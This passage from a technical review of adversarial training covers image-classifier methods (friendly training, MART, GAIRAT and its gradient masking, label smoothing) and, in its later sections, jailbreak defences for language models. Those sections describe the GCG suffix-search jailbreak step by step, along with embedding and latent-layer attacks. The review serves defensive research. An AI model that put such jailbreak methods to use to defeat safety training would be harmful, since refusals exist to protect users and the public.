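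AGAT's best scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are 5 to 9 points below the averages for N-FGSM, a fast one-step method, in the benchmark that Pan used, even though N-FGSM was tested with AutoAttack. The gap may be due to short training, since the latest AGAT checkpoint that Asante and colleagues analyse comes from epoch 16 and their ordinary CIFAR-10 model reached only 83.5% clean accuracy. A selection rule that helps early in training may also no longer help by the end.

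The random baselines look especially doubtful, because something other than the choice of images seems to have worsened their results. Attacking fewer images should raise clean accuracy, as it did for Losch and colleagues. But in both newer papers, the CIFAR-10 model trained with random selection had lower clean accuracy than the model trained entirely on attacked images, by 7.5 points in Ye and colleagues' experiment and 2.4 in Asante and colleagues'. In Asante and colleagues' experiments, random selection also gave slightly better robust accuracy at a 20% share than at 30% on every dataset, whereas robustness in Losch and colleagues' experiments generally grew with the share.

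Ye and colleagues' test attack may also have been too weak. Their model without adversarial training kept 11.6% accuracy under PGD-40 with a budget that should be 8/255. Asante and colleagues' equivalent model scored 0.0%, as did the one that Shafahi and colleagues attacked with PGD-20. If the attack failed on a tenth of the images with an undefended model, it probably failed on some with the other models too.

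Neither paper reports results under AutoAttack. Ye and colleagues list it in their experimental setup, but their tables include only PGD-40 results. AGAT's appendix contains two proofs and no further tests, so AGAT's lead could come partly from gradient masking, though there is no particular sign of it.

### Whether informed selection beats random selection

Informed selection has not reliably beaten random selection. Losch and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison, using AutoAttack and repeated random subsets, and found no consistent advantage for choosing hard images. Another group tried the margin rule and did not reproduce its advantage on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues note that random subsets also outperformed an earlier loss-based pruning method on clean accuracy, robustness and speed.

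Some evidence does favor selection rules over random selection. In addition to AGAT's results, Mendonça and colleagues found that their loss rule beat random selection on CIFAR-10, mainly in clean accuracy. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that GradMatch coresets gave lower robust error than random subsets of the same size. The coreset result may not apply to the other methods, which still train on clean copies of the images they don't attack. Images left out of a coreset aren't used at all, so a bad choice loses more information.

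Losch and colleagues' comparison is also limited because they fixed each subset before training, using an ordinary classifier. It therefore doesn't rule out an advantage for rules that update the selection as the model changes. AGAT is the most promising of these rules, and testing it against a fully trained baseline, with AutoAttack and several random seeds, would resolve much of the doubt about it.

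Until then, a developer who wants to attack fewer images should start with a random subset. It needs no extra classifier or per-image gradients, which can take more compute to obtain than the skipped attacks save. Attacking mainly easy images wastes most of the effort, and attacking only a small set of the hardest ones risks a collapse under L-infinity attacks, but a random subset avoids both problems.

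## Choosing how hard each adversarial example should be, and how much it counts

PGD-10 may fail to fool the model on one image but push another far into a wrong class. Ordinary adversarial training uses both results as they are and gives them equal weight. A developer can instead stop the attack early on the second image, or change how much each image counts in the loss. Methods that do this differ in whether they put more or less emphasis on the hardest examples.

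### Friendly adversarial training

An attacker only needs to change the label, however confident the wrong answer is. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* therefore proposes training on the mildest example that fools the model, not the worst one. Its method, friendly adversarial training, replaces the inner maximum of the min-max objective with a minimum under a constraint:

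$$\tilde x = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta, x', y) - \min_k L(\theta, x', k) \ge \rho$$

The constraint requires the loss for the correct class y to exceed the loss for some wrong class k by at least ρ. If no perturbation causes a misclassification, the method trains on the one with the highest loss, as in standard adversarial training.

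In practice, the method runs PGD and stops it early:

1. Start from the original image and check the model's label.
2. While the label is correct, take ordinary PGD steps.
3. Once the label is wrong, take τ more steps and stop.
4. Stop after K steps in any case.

Suppose each step lowers the correct class's lead by 0.2, and an image starts with a lead of 0.5. The label flips after three steps, at −0.1. With τ = 1, the method takes one more step and trains on the example at −0.3, while PGD-10 would continue to −1.5. An image that starts with a lead of 3 still has a lead of 1 after ten steps, so both methods train on the same example. Setting τ equal to K gives ordinary PGD training.

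The argument for stopping early is that the worst examples can land among ordinary examples of another class, so the model has to separate inputs it represents almost identically. The paper illustrates this with a small network and two CIFAR-10 classes. In one of the network's later layers, PGD-20 examples from the two classes overlapped heavily, while examples from attacks that stopped as soon as the model's prediction changed overlapped much less.

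Clean accuracy fell steadily as τ rose, but robust accuracy stopped improving at about τ = 2. The paper recommends trying values from 0 to 3. Stopping early also saves computation, especially at the start of training, when the model is easy to fool. The attacks become longer as the model improves, so the method works as a curriculum without a schedule. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that attacks need to converge well only late in training.

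The table gives the paper's CIFAR-10 results, in percent, at a test budget of about 8/255. The last column uses PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss. The paper's figures for ordinary PGD and TRADES come from earlier work.

| Training | Training budget | Clean | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 87.30 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
| Friendly PGD | 8/255 | 89.34 | 46.13 | 46.82 |
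| Friendly PGD | 16/255 | 87.00 | 49.86 | 48.65 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 8/255 | 84.92 | 56.61 | 54.47 |
| Friendly TRADES | 8/255 | 86.60 | 55.98 | 54.29 |
| Friendly TRADES | 16/255 | 84.39 | 57.12 | 54.36 |

At the same training perturbation budget, friendly training raised clean accuracy by about 2 points and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. In a separate experiment with ResNet-18, it continued to work at budgets above about 15/255, where ordinary PGD training essentially failed.

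The gain in clean accuracy is more convincing than the gain in robustness, because Rice and colleagues' early-stopped PGD model reached 57.7% robust accuracy, far above the 49.86% of the best friendly PGD model.

### MART

MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) leaves the attack alone and changes the weights. Wang, Zou and colleagues proposed it in 2020, on the grounds that images the model already misclassifies before any attack need different treatment. Like TRADES, it penalises the difference between the model's outputs on the clean image x and the attacked image x′, but it multiplies the penalty by the model's doubt about the clean image:

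$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)$$

Here p_y(x) is the probability the model gives the correct class. An image with a probability of 0.9 gets a factor of 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.2 gets a factor of 0.8, so the second image's penalty counts eight times as much. MART adds this penalty to a classification loss on the attacked image. That loss also lowers the probability of the most likely wrong class.

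MART's factor is small for an image that the model classifies correctly and confidently, even if an attack easily changes the prediction. ARoW, the method in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022), instead uses the probability that the model gives the correct class after the attack. If an attack lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.3, ARoW's factor is 0.7, while MART's remains 0.1.

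MART compares better with TRADES under PGD than under stricter tests. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with PGD and with adaptive auto attack, a faster alternative to AutoAttack. MART scored 59.1% under PGD, slightly above TRADES at 58.5%, but 52.2% under the stricter adaptive auto attack, where TRADES scored 54.1%.

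### GAIRAT's weights

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduces GAIRAT, which weights each image by how quickly PGD can change its predicted label. The paper observes that even large networks can't fit all their adversarial training examples in 100 epochs, and argues that a model with limited capacity should use it on images near the decision boundary. More and more images become hard to attack as training progresses, and the paper suggests that these images come to dominate training and cause robust overfitting.

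GAIRAT runs all K steps of PGD and counts the steps before which the model still classifies the image correctly. This count, κ, stands in for the distance to the decision boundary. An image that the model misclassifies before any attack has κ = 0. The weight is

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

The method divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch. The parameter λ controls how sharply the weights fall, and a very large λ gives every image the same weight, as in ordinary PGD training. With K = 10, the formula gives these weights before the division.

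| λ | κ = 0 | κ = 5 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.9997 | 0.119 | 0.000006 |
| 0 | 0.99995 | 0.500 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 1.0000 | 0.982 | 0.0025 |

At λ = 0, an image with κ = 0 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with κ = 10. Suppose a batch of 100 images has 10 with κ = 0, 30 with κ = 5 and 60 with κ = 10. The 60 most secure images together carry about 0.01% of the total weight, so GAIRAT effectively removes them from the update.

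Like Ye and colleagues' margin rule, GAIRAT begins with a warm-up period, during which all images have equal weight.

### The attack that broke GAIRAT

GAIRAT's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 was 53.76%, about 7 points higher than that of ordinary PGD training. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained the model with its developers' code. The only change they made to the test was to multiply the model's output scores by 10 during the attack, before converting them to probabilities. This changes the gradients that PGD follows without changing any of the model's decisions.

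The table shows the effect on three models, in percent. The stronger PGD test uses 40 steps and five random restarts. The unscaled figures are those reported for each method.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-20, scores × 10 | Stronger PGD | Stronger PGD, scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.62 | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| Friendly PGD | 88.18 | 46.79 | 68.63 | 45.80 | 69.30 |
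| GAIRAT | 85.49 | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

Scaling lowered GAIRAT's score under PGD-20 by almost 10 points. For the other two models, it only weakened the attack, so their lowest scores are the unscaled ones. If we compare the lowest score in each row, GAIRAT drops from first place to last, nearly 3 points behind ordinary PGD training.

Hitaj and colleagues attribute GAIRAT's original score to gradient masking. They argue that its weights bias the model towards some examples, and that scaling the model's logits restores a useful gradient. But a weak gradient can't fully explain the score, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so its steps stay the same size unless the gradient becomes exactly zero.

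Scaling probably also helps by changing the gradient's direction. Suppose a model gives three classes scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and the first is correct. The probabilities are about 38%, 34% and 28%. Cross-entropy pushes each wrong class up in proportion to its probability, so only 55% of the push goes to the runner-up, the easiest class to reach. With the scores multiplied by 10, the probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 4%, and the runner-up gets 88% of the push. When a model's scores are close together, PGD can therefore divide the push among too many classes. GAIRAT may encourage such scores, since it barely trains on the images the model could classify most confidently.

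Running PGD for more steps didn't expose the problem. Hitaj and colleagues report that a test with 200 very small steps, which GAIRAT's developers had suggested, hardly lowered accuracy. They did not run AutoAttack, whose score-ratio loss should be less vulnerable to this kind of masking.

The result discredits GAIRAT's reported lead but doesn't prove that every scheme favouring vulnerable images fails. The model kept over 43% accuracy, and a gentler weighting might distort its outputs less.

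### Choosing among several versions of an image

*Batch-in-Batch* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) attacks several copies of each image from different starting points and then chooses which results to train on. It spreads out the starting points using Latin hypercube sampling. For example, with four copies and a starting range of −8 to 8, it divides the range for each pixel value into four equal bands and starts each copy in a different band. All images in a batch share the same set of starting points, which saves computation.

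They compare three rules for choosing among the attacked copies:

- The closest-example rule keeps one copy of each image: the misclassified one closest to the original, or the farthest copy if the model classifies all of them correctly. This is similar to friendly training.
- The greedy rule keeps every misclassified copy and drops the rest.
- The balanced rule works like the greedy rule but adds the clean images to the pool, so it also keeps any clean image that the model misclassifies.

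The table gives accuracy under PGD-50 at 8/255 for a wide network, in percent.

| Training attack | Rule | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | One copy, no selection | 44.82 | 42.03 | 23.75 |
| N-FGSM | Closest | 43.91 | 42.56 | 24.32 |
| N-FGSM | Greedy | 47.11 | 55.37 | 23.14 |
| N-FGSM | Balanced | 46.72 | 51.48 | 21.39 |
| PGD-10 | One copy, no selection | 46.33 | 51.64 | 25.23 |
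| PGD-10 | Closest | 46.39 | 50.78 | 25.76 |
| PGD-10 | Greedy | 49.61 | 59.38 | 23.44 |
| PGD-10 | Balanced | 48.34 | 60.08 | 22.27 |

The greedy rule raised accuracy by about 2 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 to 13 on SVHN, but lowered it on CIFAR-100. Wu and colleagues suggest that the rule discards useful examples there because the dataset has few images per class. The better starting points contributed little. With a smaller network and a perturbation limit of 16/255, they raised accuracy by 0.2 points with greedy N-FGSM training and 0.8 with greedy PGD training.

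The extra copies increase training time, but not in proportion to their number. Greedy N-FGSM with four copies took only about twice as long as plain N-FGSM, partly because the greedy rule leaves fewer examples to train on as the model improves.

The greedy rule also implicitly reweights images. Each image counts once for every misclassified copy, so one with four misclassified copies counts four times and one that resists every attack doesn't count at all. Like GAIRAT, the rule therefore puts all the emphasis on images that are easy to attack. Wu and colleagues also found that greedy training made the models much less confident, and nearly flat outputs are the likely cause of GAIRAT's misleading PGD score. They tested robustness only with PGD-50, so part of the greedy rule's gain may be masking. A test with scaled scores or AutoAttack would help settle this.

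### The case against hard examples

Lee and colleagues argue that some hard examples make a model less robust and that training should use them less. They measure an image's difficulty by how often the model misclassifies its clean version during the first part of training. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, they removed the 10,000 hardest of the 50,000 training images. Robust accuracy under adaptive auto attack rose from 51.8% to 53.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%. That drop is hard to reconcile with GAIRAT's premise that secure images hinder training.

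They argue that this happens because the model can only memorise the hardest images. In their experiments, ordinary training on just the 10,000 hardest images still reached 77.6% clean accuracy, about the same as with the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest images reached only 8.7% robust accuracy, worse than random guessing, compared with 39.6% for the easiest. Losch and colleagues saw a similar failure when they attacked only the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10.

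They also gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels. Robust accuracy at the end of training was 45.7%, compared with 46.1% with the correct labels and 48.8% with the images removed. The correct labels therefore added almost nothing to robustness, but they did help clean accuracy, which fell from 86.8% to 82.3% with random labels.

Another of their tests is less informative. It used the 5,000 hardest images, which they had chosen because models usually misclassify them even without an attack. We would therefore expect a model trained without these images to score near zero on them under attack, and it classified 0% correctly. A model trained with them classified up to 100% correctly under attack.

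Lee and colleagues support the explanation with a theorem about a linear model trained on normal examples, which have a robust feature, and hard examples, which have only fragile features and a feature the model memorises. They prove that adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy, but the theorem gives little idea of the size of the drop. With 90 normal examples and 10 hard ones, the model's weight on the robust feature is only 0.6% lower than with no hard examples.

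### Softer labels instead of removal

On CIFAR-10, the benefit of removing the hardest images began to shrink when more than 20% were removed, and the best cutoff depended on the perturbation budget. At a budget of 2/255, removing the hardest 10% slightly lowered robust accuracy, from 83.0% to 82.7% with PGD training and from 84.3% to 83.7% with TRADES.

Lee and colleagues therefore keep every image and soften the labels of the hard ones. Their method, difficulty proportional label smoothing, rescales the difficulty scores to a range from 0 to 1. An image with difficulty s gets a target probability for the correct class of

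$$t = 1 - (1-\lambda)s$$

and the remaining probability is divided evenly among the other classes. With λ = 0.5, the easiest image keeps a target of 1, an image with difficulty 0.4 gets 0.8, and the hardest gets 0.5. The model no longer has to become certain about images that it could only memorise.

The next table compares the methods, in percent, under adaptive auto attack at 8/255. Lee and colleagues trained normally for 90 epochs, then applied each method and continued to epoch 110. Uniform smoothing softens every label equally, and in most of the comparisons it softens them by about as much on average as the method it is compared with. STL-10 is a small set of photographs in ten classes.

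| Dataset and loss | No change | Hardest 10% removed | Uniform smoothing | Smoothing by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 51.80 | 52.56 | 51.99 | 54.03 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 54.08 | 54.64 | 54.02 | 55.19 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 27.36 | 28.05 | 27.67 | 29.33 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 28.05 | 29.01 | 27.83 | 29.68 |
| SVHN, PGD | 35.20 | 40.87 | 38.44 | 42.01 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 47.46 | 47.79 | 46.37 | 49.05 |
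| STL-10, PGD | 33.12 | 33.15 | 32.05 | 34.75 |
| STL-10, TRADES | 33.16 | 34.91 | 33.99 | 36.06 |

Smoothing by difficulty beat the alternatives in all eight comparisons, and clean accuracy never fell by more than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, giving hard images less weight in the loss also raised robust accuracy, from 51.8% to 53.2%. This is the opposite of GAIRAT's approach, and the gain held under a stricter test than the one GAIRAT had originally passed.

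The SVHN results show why the stricter test matters. With PGD training, smoothing by difficulty raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 52.9% to 76.5%, a gain of almost 24 points, but the gain under the stricter adaptive auto attack was less than 7 points. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this gap resembles gradient masking. Batch-in-Batch also reported its largest gains on SVHN, but tested them only with PGD.

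Much of the benefit comes from reducing robust overfitting. In longer runs, the model's robust accuracy on test images began to fall just as it started to fit the hardest training images. Smoothing by difficulty reached 54.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 52.8% to 53.5% for other remedies for robust overfitting, including one that combines weight averaging with softened outputs. Adding weight averaging raised the 54.0% to 55.9%, so the two remedies don't fully overlap.

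### Whether "hard" means the same thing

The two sides are mostly discussing different images. GAIRAT treats an image as hard if a short attack fools the current model, whereas Lee and colleagues treat it as hard if the model repeatedly misclassifies it without any attack. The next table applies the methods to three invented images, with GAIRAT's λ set to 0 and ten PGD steps.

| Image | Correct-class probability | κ | GAIRAT weight | MART factor | Lee and colleagues |
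|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, misclassified in every epoch | 0.05 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | Hardest: remove or soften |
| Always correct, but close to the boundary | 0.60 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | Easy: leave alone |
| Always correct and far from the boundary | 0.99 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | Easy: leave alone |

GAIRAT and MART emphasise the first image while Lee and colleagues suppress it, but the methods don't conflict over the second. An image that is easy to attack can still teach the model something useful about the boundary, while an image with a wrong label can only mislead it. GAIRAT gives both nearly the same weight. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* mentions that a developer might discard misclassified images far from the boundary as outliers, but its own method gives them large weights.

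Losch and colleagues' entropy measure differs again, because a confidently misclassified image can count as easy. Their finding that random subsets work about as well as subsets of hard examples therefore doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues.

The choice of measure matters less when the options are all based on how well a model learns an image. Lee and colleagues tried four such measures for smoothing, including one computed from ordinary training. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 52.7% to 54.0%, compared with 51.8% without smoothing. They didn't test PGD step counts as a measure.

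One of their experiments suggests that the two approaches can work together. Adding smoothing by difficulty to MART raised its robust accuracy from 52.2% to 53.2% with almost no change in clean accuracy. The gain was smaller when they measured difficulty with MART itself instead of a separate TRADES model. They attribute this to MART's weights biasing the scores. A developer who wants to emphasise images near the boundary should therefore first soften the labels of images that the model keeps misclassifying without an attack. It is better to find these images using a model trained with equal weights.

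## Generating adversaries for language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can often get a model to comply by rewording the request or adding text to it, which is called a jailbreak. Adversarial training for language models generates jailbreaks, or changes inside the model that act like them, and trains the model to refuse despite them. The min-max objective still describes the goal, but the attacker now wants a particular kind of reply instead of any wrong label, and the input is text.

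### Why text is harder to attack than pixels

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD can change a pixel slightly, but an attacker can only replace a token with a different one. One common attack adds a suffix of tokens to the request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, far too many to try.

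Gradients are less useful for attacking language models than for attacking image models. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient describes how the loss changes when an embedding moves a little, but replacing a token moves it a long way. Suppose an embedding is a single number e, the attacker wants to minimise the loss (e − 1)², and the current token is at 0, where the slope is −2. For a token at 3, the gradient predicts that the loss will fall by 6, but it rises from 1 to 4. For a token at 1.2, the gradient predicts a smaller fall of 2.4, and the loss drops to 0.04. The attacker can therefore use the gradient to choose candidate replacements, but has to run the model to find out which ones work.

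Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the attack introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), works this way. For a request x, it looks for a suffix s that makes the model likely to begin its reply with a chosen harmful text:

$$\min_s \; -\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x \oplus s)$$

The symbol ⊕ means that the suffix follows the request. Each step of the search has four parts:

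1. Compute the gradient for every possible token at every position in the suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the K tokens with the largest predicted improvement, as *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) describes.
3. Build many candidate suffixes, each with one token replaced from the shortlist, and run the model on all of them.
4. Keep the best candidate.

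A GCG attack with 512 candidates per step and 500 steps takes 256,000 model evaluations, while PGD-10 on an image takes ten forward and backward passes. In the original experiments, GCG succeeded on nearly every request tested against the chat model Vicuna-7B.

R2D2, an adversarial training method that uses GCG, saves computation by keeping a pool of suffixes and improving them as training continues. According to *MixAT* (2025), R2D2 still takes more than 100 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters. Attacks that rewrite the whole prompt need fewer queries and less computation per candidate, according to *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), but many of them need a second language model to do the rewriting.

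### Training on short suffixes

A developer can make suffix attacks less expensive by training on shorter suffixes than attackers will use. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) finds that robustness depends on the ratio

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

where M is the number of tokens in the suffix. A lower ratio means fewer successful attacks. Training on 20 tokens and testing on 100 gives a ratio of 0.5. If attackers use 400 tokens instead, the ratio rises to 1, and training on 40 tokens brings it back to 0.5. The training length therefore only has to double when the attack length quadruples.

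The paper proves a bound containing this ratio for a simplified transformer that solves regression problems, and it finds a clear correlation between the ratio and attack success in real language models. The result describes how robustness scales, but it doesn't establish what training length is enough for a given model. It also covers only suffixes, so a model trained this way may still fail when someone rewrites the request.

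### Attacking the embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoid the token search by attacking the embeddings directly. Embeddings can change by any amount, so PGD works on them almost as it does on pixels:

1. Take a harmful request x, a harmful reply to it, and a safe reply such as a short refusal.
2. Convert the request into embeddings and add a perturbation δ to them.
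3. Run ten steps of PGD on δ to make the harmful reply more likely, keeping the change to each token's embedding within the budget.
4. Update the weights so that the model refuses despite the perturbation.

One approach perturbs token embeddings, limiting each perturbation to 5–10% of the average size of an embedding, depending on the model. The perturbed embeddings usually match no real token, so no user could type them. Training on them is useful only if the resulting robustness carries over to text.

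Xhonneux and colleagues found that generating an adversarial example with R2D2 takes about 128 times as many forward and backward passes as with their own method. Over all of training, R2D2 took 299 times as many.

### The CAT and CAPO losses

Their first method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), has a loss with three terms:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x+\delta) + \log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x+\delta)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{D_u}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

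The first term moves the model towards the refusal, and the second moves it away from the harmful reply. The third trains the model on ordinary harmless conversations, called utility data, because without them it can learn to refuse everything.

Suppose the attacked model gives the refusal a probability of 0.1 and the harmful reply 0.5. The first two terms sum to 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61. Swapping the two probabilities lowers the sum to −1.61. The second term has no lower limit, so training could keep reducing it long after the model is safe. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore flatten both terms past a cut-off, where their gradients shrink to a thousandth of their normal size.

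The attack raises the probability of the harmful reply but ignores the refusal term, so this is not quite the min-max objective. A perturbation that made the refusal less likely might increase the loss more. Xhonneux and colleagues left that attack for later work.

Their second method, CAPO, needs no utility data. It compares the current model θ with the original model θ₀:

$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x)}, \qquad \min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

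Here h measures how much more the attacked model favours refusing than the original model did without an attack. Suppose the original model's log-probabilities were −1 for the refusal and −5 for the harmful reply, a lead of 4 for refusing. Under attack, the current model gives −3 and −2, a lead of −1, so h is −5. With β = 0.25, the target is 2 and the loss is 49. The loss reaches zero when the attacked model favours refusing by 6, and it rises again after that. The model therefore gains nothing by moving ever further from its original behaviour. (The published formula has a minus sign in front, which suits a related loss called DPO but would push h away from its target here.)

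Xhonneux and colleagues tested models with 2 to 7 billion parameters against three attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, which uses another language model to repeatedly rewrite the request. Both training methods made the models much more robust, and in the best cases no attack succeeded.

They also found a flaw in earlier tests of helpfulness, which had left out the chat template (the formatting that marks each speaker's turn) even though safety tests had included it. When both kinds of test used the template, the model trained with R2D2 often refused harmless questions.

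### Why embedding attacks help against text attacks

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a theoretical explanation. They study a simplified transformer that receives N worked examples of a regression problem and then solves a new one. The attacker can change M of the examples by up to ρ each. After training on embedding perturbations of size ε, the model's worst-case error is at most

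$$\mathcal{O}\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which describe how much it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger ε lowers the bound, even though the attacker changes the inputs rather than the embeddings. The two kinds of robustness can therefore be connected, but reducing the permitted error doesn't prove that the actual error falls, and real language models are much more complicated.

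The bound is also lower when the singular values are similar in size. With ε = 0.5, the sum divided by the denominator is about 1.9 for singular values of 1 and 1, but 41 for 0.5 and 1.5. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on the variance of the singular values to CAT's loss and call the result ER-CAT.

The table gives their results in percent. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the model's answers to an older reference model's. Before adversarial training, GCG's success rate ranged from 11% on Llama-3.1-8B to 85% on Vicuna-7B.

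| Model | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, ER-CAT | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6 | 16.4 | 7.8 | 16.0 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6 | 15.6 | 13.4 | 4.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
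| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 | 16.8 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 18.0 | 16.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

CAT made every model less helpful, and Mistral's win rate fell from 91% to 16%. ER-CAT restored much of the lost helpfulness on Vicuna but made Llama-3.1 even less helpful. It improved robustness most on Llama-2, where helpfulness fell only a little further.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from the new penalty. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT but only 0.1 in ER-CAT. A lower weight alone should make a model more helpful and less robust, as happened with Vicuna and Mistral. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect on the two models they tried. Running CAT with an adversarial loss weight of 0.1 would separate the two effects.

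### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack from the embeddings to a later layer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits the model into a part f, which turns text into activations at some layer, and a part g, which turns those activations into a reply. PGD then searches for a perturbation of limited L2 size that makes the harmful reply likely, and the model trains to give the safe one:

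$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y_{\text{safe}}\big)\big]$$

The perturbation acts on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. If f contains only the embedding layer, this is the same kind of attack as in CAT. At a later layer, the attack can directly alter the model's representation of the request, without finding an input that would cause the same change. It also takes less computation per step, since only the layers after the perturbation are rerun.

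Developers have mostly chosen the layer by experiment. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a 1.4-billion-parameter model resisted GCG much better with a small trainable correction module in an early or middle layer than in a late one. They argue that by the last layers, the perturbation has spread too far for a small module to remove. They varied where the correction was applied, not where the attack was, so their result only suggests that very late layers are also a poor place to attack during training.

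### Low-rank defence and surrogate models

He and colleagues' main aim was to make LAT less expensive. They freeze the model and train only a low-rank correction to its activations:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The matrix R picks out a few directions in the activation h, and the correction replaces the values along those directions with learned ones. Correcting only the last token worked badly, because later layers copy information from the other attacked tokens. Correcting the last 20 tokens instead lowered GCG's success rate from 61% to 26%.

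They also run the attack on a smaller surrogate, made by removing 25% of the neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks, and apply the resulting perturbation to the full model. They choose which neurons to keep by multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient and adding up the absolute values. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the surrogate cut computation by about 20% but raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing half the neurons raised it to 89%, and removing 25% at random raised it to 95%. As with ensemble adversarial training on images, an attack made on another model helps only if it also works on the model being trained.

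The table shows results for classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. The GCG columns give the success rate of GCG in percent, and the compute columns give the number of operations per training step, in trillions.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, GCG | Compute | Qwen-2.5-3B, GCG | Compute | Pythia-1.4B, GCG | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | – | 99 | – | 97 | – |
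| R2D2 | 58 | 3,750 | 35 | 331 | 19 | 162 |
| CAT | 8 | 185 | 35 | 76 | 19 | 32 |
| LAT | 2 | 167 | 10 | 66 | 14 | 29 |
| Low-rank with surrogate | 15 | 140 | 26 | 39 | 33 | 20 |

LAT resisted GCG better than R2D2, even though R2D2 was trained on GCG suffixes and LAT was not. He and colleagues note that R2D2 might improve with more training.

Their method used 30% less computation than LAT on average, but GCG succeeded against it at least twice as often as against LAT. On Qwen, random suffixes succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 6% for LAT. Peak memory fell by 57–74%, which may matter more to a developer whose hardware can't fit LAT. Accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed between 94% and 98%. Helpfulness doesn't apply to a classifier, and the results may not carry over to chat models, which can produce a harmful reply in many ways.

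### Combining paraphrases with continuous attacks

A paraphrase can lie much further from the original request than a small change to its embeddings. MixAT therefore rewrites the request first and then attacks the embeddings of the new version. Its search space is

$$\{x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\; \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\}$$

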